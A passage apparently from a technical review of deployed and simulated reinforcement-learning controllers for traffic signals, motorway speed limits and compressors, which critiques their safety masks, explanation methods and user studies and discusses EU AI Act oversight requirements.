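Later German projects have moved cautiously toward deployment. KIVI Projektkonsortium's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Verkehrssystem Ingolstadts (KIVI)* describes a learned controller for a whole network of signals in Ingolstadt. The controller adjusts only certain timing parameters, called T-times, that existing signal controllers use. The consortium chose this design to keep the system safe and to preserve the green waves that let drivers pass several lights without stopping. The policy trains in simulation on demand estimated from real road sensors, which does not amount to deployment. The Lemgo institute's follow-up, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, ran from June 2024 to December 2025 and planned to evaluate linked junctions in a simulation of a street in Bremerhaven, again with a separate safety controller.

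*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a learned controller cut average delays in simulation by 11% to 32% compared with a well-tuned conventional one. But it also lists problems to solve before such controllers are ready for the field, including simplified signal timings in many studies and too little testing under changing traffic.

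### Variable speed limits on Interstate 24

The Nashville system has a much longer record. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned policy that sets the limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24. When a queue forms, the signs upstream show progressively lower limits so that drivers slow down before they reach it.

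Each sign runs a copy of the same network. Its inputs are the limit that the next sign down the road intends to show, and the average speed and occupancy from two traffic sensors. Its actions are limits of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph. The team went through four steps:

1. They trained eight copies together on a simulated seven-mile stretch, then tested 34 copies on a simulation of the full westbound route.
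2. They added an action mask and several further corrections, which they call safety guards.
3. They fed the controller live sensor data without letting it change the signs, which is shadow running in the strict sense.
4. On 8 March 2024 they connected it to the signs.

From then on, the system made a decision for every sign every 30 seconds, day and night. By the end of April it had made about ten million decisions, affecting some eight million trips. It was still running when the paper appeared in July 2024, so it counts as routine operation.

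The mask enforces a US standard that lets the speed limit fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next in a slowdown. If the next sign is going to show 30, the mask removes 50, 60 and 70, leaving 30 and 40. The lowest limit is always available, so this mask can never block every action, and the designers need no fallback action for that case.

The policy was trained without this mask. Its reward encouraged gradual slowdowns, but in testing the policy could still choose too large a drop. As with Yun and colleagues' drone, adding the mask only after training may have reduced performance, in this case traffic flow. Measuring any loss would require training a version with the mask.

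After the mask, the safety guards can still change the limit:

- **Matching the traffic.** If the network chooses 30, or chooses 70 on a crowded road, the program replaces its choice with the measured speed rounded up to a multiple of ten, within the permitted range.
- **Legal maximum.** Some stretches have a maximum of 55 or 65 mph, and the program lowers any limit above it.
- **Isolated peaks.** If drivers would see 30, then 60, then 50, the program lowers the 60 to 30.

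These corrections interact with the mask. Suppose the program plans to show 70 on one sign, so the mask allows 70 on the sign upstream as well. If slow traffic then causes the program to lower the downstream sign to 40, drivers would see the limit drop by 30 mph between the two signs. To prevent this, the program has to pass the corrected limit, not the planned one, to the upstream sign. A proof about the mask alone would not cover the limits that drivers see.

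The road authority asked for limits that match traffic speed partly so that they could be "easily explained to motorists". Zhang and colleagues accepted that this ruled out more exotic ways of dissolving traffic jams. This is an unusual approach to explanation because it restricts the controller to behaviour that people can understand without knowing anything about the network. The explanation "the sign shows 40 because traffic is moving at just under 40" is true when the guard replaces a limit, but when the network chooses 40 by itself, it may be plausible without being faithful to how the network made that choice.

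The learned policy made up to 98% of the final decisions without intervention from the guards. Even at 98%, the guards would have stepped in about 200,000 times in ten million decisions. The figure also appears to leave out the mask's effect, since the mask rules out actions before the network chooses and so never overrules a choice. Measuring how much the policy relies on the mask would require logging its preferences before masking.

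The mask controls the signs, but drivers can ignore them, so it does not guarantee safe driving either. For training, Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply.

### A compressed-air controller with penalties

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory. The controller uses penalties instead of the masks used in the road systems, and it has no attention layer. They report energy savings of about 4% over the factory's installed controller.

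The learned controller was tested in simulation, not on the factory's compressors. The researchers built a simulator from about two weeks of recorded operation, trained the policy in it and tested the policy against the recorded demand for air. The 4% saving is for one representative day. A saving that small could also be partly an error in the simulator, whose power curves for the variable-speed compressors are fitted to measured data.

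On that day the pressure stayed below the system's limit of 8 bar, although nothing in the controller enforced the limit. Bezold and colleagues conclude that the policy has internalised it. They may be right, but the algorithm used here is model-free, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

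The published reward also has a puzzling gap. It subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for switching compressors too often and this penalty for pressure:

P = α · max(0, p/p_ref − 1)

Here p is the pressure, p_ref the reference pressure, and α the size of the penalty. P is zero whenever the pressure is below the reference, so a controller that left every compressor off would incur no penalty and get the highest possible reward while the factory ran out of air. The trained controller didn't do this, so the program probably included some limit or penalty that the formula omits.

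### How the factory study explained its controller

Bezold and colleagues used three methods to explain the controller. First, they tested the network's response directly by fixing the pressure, varying the forecast demand and recording the output. Second, they averaged the gradients of the output over 800 random states. Third, they used SHAP, which divides an output among the inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be introduced.

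Suppose the network's average output is 20% of capacity. Accounting for the current pressure alone raises it to 50%, accounting for the forecast alone raises it to 30%, and accounting for both raises it to 80%. Pressure adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 40. The forecast adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two SHAP values add up to the full 60-point difference, whereas attention weights would not.

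The controller behaved sensibly in the direct tests. Its output rose with forecast demand and jumped at the points where another compressor started. SHAP usefully explained a case where the inputs conflicted, with pressure at its maximum and forecast demand at 100%. The forecast pushed the output up by 3.5 units and the pressure pushed it down by 5.6, so the controller reduced its output.

The overall rankings were less stable than the paper's summary suggests. Pressure always came first, but the score of the next demand forecast varied greatly between versions of the system. The table gives that score as a share of the score for pressure:

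| Version | SHAP | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One compressor, one forecast step | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Three compressors, one forecast step | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Three compressors, three forecast steps | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Three compressors, five forecast steps | 0.69 | 0.43 |

In the last version, the current level of one compressor had a SHAP score of 0.60, too high to call minor. An engineer who learned from one version that the forecast matters as much as the pressure would be wrong about the next version. Some of this variation is reasonable because each version has different inputs, but some may come from retraining.

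Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on a controller after only five rounds of training, and it ranked a compressor's level above the pressure. This supports the method because it shows that the later ranking comes from training. But they then treat agreement with physical intuition as grounds for trust, when such agreement shows only that an explanation is plausible. The direct tests are better evidence because they measured what the controller did when its inputs changed.

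The paper mentions one deployed industrial system, DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning to cool data centres, with efficiency gains of up to 40%. It doesn't describe how the system enforced its limits or what explanations its operators received.

### What a clean record can show

Live trials are the best way to discover that a radio link fails or that nobody has the authority to approve a controller. They are a poor way to show that accidents are rare. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of a violation, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

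(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after n trials without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 3/n.

The table applies the rule to the cases above as if each had a perfect record. The ten million decisions on Interstate 24 correspond to about 52 days.

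| Imagined clean record | Trials | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed air, one simulated day | 1 | unusable | 95% of days |
| Lemgo, nine comparison periods | 9 | 33% | 28% of periods |
| Interstate 24, 52 days | 52 | 5.8% | 5.6% of days |

Counting decisions instead of days makes the limit look stricter without changing it. Ten million decisions without a violation would put the limit at three in ten million, but the system makes about 193,000 decisions a day, so that rate still allows a violation every 17 days, the same as in the table. Counting decisions also makes the independence assumption much less credible, because all 67 signs run the same network. A storm that causes errors at one sign may cause them at every sign for an hour, producing thousands of bad decisions.

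When a mask enforces a rule, the proof is the main evidence that the rule holds, and a clean record mainly checks the proof's assumptions, such as correct code and accurate sensors. We can't tell from the record how much each safeguard contributed. In Lemgo, the existing controller would have refused an illegal request even if the policy had no mask. On Interstate 24, the mask, the guards and the policy's training all push towards gradual slowdowns. Separating their effects would require either a careful log of what each one changed or a comparison on live traffic with one safeguard removed, which no road authority should allow.

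To show with 95% confidence that a signal controller causes fewer than one serious accident per million hours, engineers would need three million hours of operation without one. That would take about 340 years at one junction, or four months at a thousand junctions if they all ran the same controller and failed independently. The Lemgo team expects to train a separate network for each junction and recommends retraining as traffic changes, so hours from different junctions, or from before and after retraining, could not simply be added together.

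## What operators and regulators need from an explanation

Since an accident-free record cannot show that accidents are rare, the people who approve or supervise a learned controller also depend on explanations of it. A useful explanation helps them predict what the controller will do or notice when it is about to fail. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may only make them trust the controller more. User studies often measure only one outcome, usually trust or satisfaction.

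### Predicting the next move

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh et al., 2022) measured prediction and trust separately. The researchers recruited 81 people online to watch a trained agent cross a small grid to a green square. The agent received a penalty for touching one kind of coloured shape, but nobody told the participants which kind. Before each crossing, they predicted whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, then scored the next two.

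After each round, one group read a sentence that named the dangerous shapes and included a phrase such as "going up feels safer". Two groups saw the agent's expected returns, one as a heatmap of the grid and the other as an average for each path. The last group saw only the correct answer.

| Explanation | Participants with both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Sentence naming the danger | 86% |
| Average expected return | 67% |
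| Heatmap of expected returns | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the sentence and no explanation was statistically significant. Each group had about 20 people, so the heatmap's lead over no explanation was only one person. The sentence also had an advantage because it named the dangerous shape, which was nearly all participants needed to know. It helped people most and received the highest average rating on every quality except trust.

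The sentences came from separate networks that learned how each source of reward affected the agent. Together, they picked the agent's actual action 72% of the time, or 76% with an extra classifier. An explanation can therefore help people predict a few test cases and still be wrong about many others.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment on saliency maps. In it, 124 people watched an agent play a strategy game. One group saw a saliency map, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

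*X-ToM* (2019) comes closer to measuring whether people catch errors, because it tested whether they could predict when an image-recognition program would succeed or fail. The program did not control anything, and the 120 participants came from a university's psychology subject pool. The paper suggests that saliency maps were of limited help because they show which part of an image is relevant, but not necessarily how the program used it.

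### Asking people whether an explanation helped

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, showed 63 people nine game scenes with the agent's action and a saliency map. More than 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent. But the participants did not have to predict anything, and the study had no comparison group without maps, so it does not support the paper's claim that the maps help users trust the agent to the right degree.

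The researchers tested faithfulness separately, by deleting the most salient pixels and measuring how quickly the agent's confidence in its action fell. Lower scores are better on this test, and on a simulated motorway their method scored 19.8, against 20.0 to 20.9 for five other methods. This difference is very small, although their method did much better than the others on some measures in other games.

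*CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants to rate statements about its explanations. They gave the highest average rating, 4.75, to the statement that the explanations were consistent with the agents' strategies. Participants could compare an explanation with what an agent did, but not with how its network computed the action, so the rating measures how plausible the explanations seemed. All six published averages are multiples of one eighth, within rounding, which suggests that only about eight people took part.

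*ReShap* (2026) has a better design, with separate tasks for comprehension and trust. In the comprehension task, people work out the agent's next action from a simpler policy that stands in for the original. This tests whether people can follow the simpler policy, but checking whether that policy matches the original would require another test.

None of these studies asked people to find a fault in a controller. A direct test could use the hypothetical car that brakes for a broken-down lorry on the opposite carriageway. Researchers would show the car's attention display to half of a group of trained supervisors and count how many in each half found the fault. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) presents a saliency method and promises studies of how useful its maps are for debugging, including in driving, but contains no human evaluation.

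### Training attention to match people's labels

Another approach is to train the controller's attention to look right. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, did this for Atari games:

1. People labelled the objects that matter in a set of game images, such as the ball and paddles in Pong.
2. A separate network learned to produce such labels for new images.
3. The controller divided each image into small squares and computed attention weights linking each square to each type of object. Its training objective combined the usual reinforcement learning loss with a penalty for differing from the labels.

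Thirty people then compared the resulting maps with two kinds of saliency map and an older attention display. More than 70% preferred the new maps in two games, and more than 80% did in the third. The question defined the best explanation as one that focuses on regions that "align with your opinion" and links them to predefined concepts. Only the new method made such links, so the wording favoured it. The researchers had also copied the older display's pictures from another team's website.

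In the tank game BattleZone, 75% of participants considered the crosshair important, but only 20% thought the controller was focusing on it. The annotators had not labelled the crosshair. The maps evidently follow the labels even when the labels differ from what players consider important.

Ji and colleagues argue that the maps are faithful because the attention weights feed directly into the action scores:

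logit of action i = Σ_c γ_c β_c,i

γ_c is the average attention weight on object type c over all the squares, and β_c,i is that type's fixed contribution to action i. Using fixed contributions is an advantage over networks whose later layers can ignore the attention weights. Lowering γ_c provably never brings the controller's action scores closer to those that object type c would produce alone.

But the same formula implies that the action depends only on the averages, not on the layout of the map. If the weights matched the labels perfectly, the average for the ball would be the same wherever the ball was, and the controller could not determine whether to move its paddle up or down. Yet it scored 20.2 out of a possible 21 in Pong. Information about the ball's position must therefore reach the action through small departures from the labels or through squares that the network supposedly ignores,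 and someone looking at the map would probably miss both.

According to a second proof, the ignored squares get weights near zero, which would rule out one of these routes. But this conflicts with the published formulas, in which ignoring a square pushes its scores towards 0, and softmax turns a row of zeros into equal weights. An action mask that used 0 instead of a large negative number would fail for the same reason.

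The study therefore shows that the maps are more agreeable, but not that they are more faithful. Zhong, Shao and McKeown's earlier work on text measured an improvement in faithfulness from similar training, but Ji and colleagues ran no removal test. The new controllers scored higher than ordinary PPO in five of six games, though their networks also had a different design. Beylier and colleagues cite a study in which the saliency of game-playing agents became more like human gaze as their scores improved. Human-like attention may thus accompany skill, but this correlation doesn't make any particular map a true account of a decision.

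### Narrowing a person's choices

A system can also improve people's decisions without explaining anything. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a learned agent shortens the list of actions and a person chooses from what remains. The system rescales the agent's values for the actions so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. Apart from a small random boost, the list contains every action whose value is at least 1 − ε. The person has no choice at ε = 0 and can choose any action at ε = 1.

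Like safety masks, these action sets limit which actions are available, but they are based on the agent's preferences rather than on a rule about what is permitted. In the invented car example, the logits for changing lane, accelerating, holding speed and braking are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are rescaled to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. With ε at 0.4, a driver could change lane, which the safety mask would have forbidden, or accelerate, but could not brake.

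In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game in which they put out a forest fire one square at a time. At the best setting, with ε near 0.1, people using the method earned 29.65% more reward than people playing alone and 2.31% more than the agent alone. The gain over playing alone is large and convincing, but the gain over the agent is small and may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose the best of many settings after seeing the results. They call for more safety research before anyone uses the method where the stakes are high.

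### An air traffic study without controllers

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) propose saliency maps as a way to build controllers' trust, but no controllers took part in the study. In the experiment, one simulated aircraft flies around one circular no-fly zone by turning five degrees left or right or continuing straight. They analyse a single sample flight.

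The saliency score for each input is the gradient of the highest estimated return with respect to that input. Near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates had the highest scores, which the paper interprets as a focus on safety. But the zone never moved during training, so the network could not learn what a change in those coordinates would mean. An input can also change the highest estimated return without changing the turn. For example, an input that raised the estimates for left, right and straight on equally would have a high score but no effect on the aircraft. Moving the zone and recording the new route would be a better test.

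### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main technical duties on high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists record keeping, transparency, accuracy and robustness among them. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately.

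Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- "correctly interpret" that output, taking into account the tools available
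- disregard or override the output
- stop the system in a safe state

These duties did not yet apply at the start of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Critical infrastructure here covers safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying electricity, gas, water and heating. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

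A traffic-signal controller falls under these rules only if it counts as a safety component. The new definition covers components meant to reduce risks to people or property, and those whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, unless their failure would be dangerous. In Lemgo, the learned controller only requested phases and the existing equipment could block unsafe ones, so the supplier could argue that the controller merely optimised traffic. That argument would be much weaker if the action mask replaced the separate safety logic, as Müller and Sabatelli proposed, because a fault in the learned system could then cause unsafe signals.

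Cars, aircraft and machinery have their own product laws, so Articles 12 to 14 don't apply to them directly. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they address systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension. It would therefore not cover a policy trained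 with reinforcement learning, like the one for avoiding no-fly zones.

### What logs, displays and removal tests contribute

The AI Act does not name a method of explanation. The table shows how far a mask log, an attention display and a removal test would each help to meet its requirements:

| Requirement | Mask log | Attention display | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Records each decision and the rules that applied | Could store the weights, but they don't give the reason | Documents testing, not operation |
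| Know the system's limits | Shows how much the policy depends on its mask | May suggest faults to investigate | Reveals specific faults |
| Interpret output correctly | Separates the rule from the policy's preference | Unreliable unless tests support it | Shows which objects changed the output in the tested scenes |
| Avoid over-reliance | Shows how often the mask overruled the policy | May increase reliance | Provides examples of failure |
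| Override or stop | No direct help | No direct help | No direct help |

Logs are most useful to investigators and maintenance staff. Nobody can read every decision that a system like the one on Interstate 24 makes, so supervisors would need a summary, such as the average probability that the policy gives to actions the mask then removes.

An attention display is available immediately, but the law requires correct interpretation. In Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's tests, about half of the objects that attention flagged at junctions were false alarms. A warning in the manual might satisfy the duty to make people aware of automation bias, even if a persuasive display made that bias worse. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

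Someone supervising a moving car doesn't have time to interpret removal tests, so engineers should run them before deployment and after each retraining. The results can then go into the operating instructions in a form people can use, such as "may brake hard for stationary lorries on the opposite carriageway".

The controls for stopping the system and for taking over from it need their own design. Switching off a car's controller at 20 m/s does not bring the car to a safe state, so a stop button has to trigger a fallback action, such as controlled braking. The designer also has to decide whether the action mask still applies when a supervisor takes over. Keeping the mask may prevent the supervisor from making a forbidden lane change to avoid a skidding lorry, but removing it allows them to pull out in front of a van.
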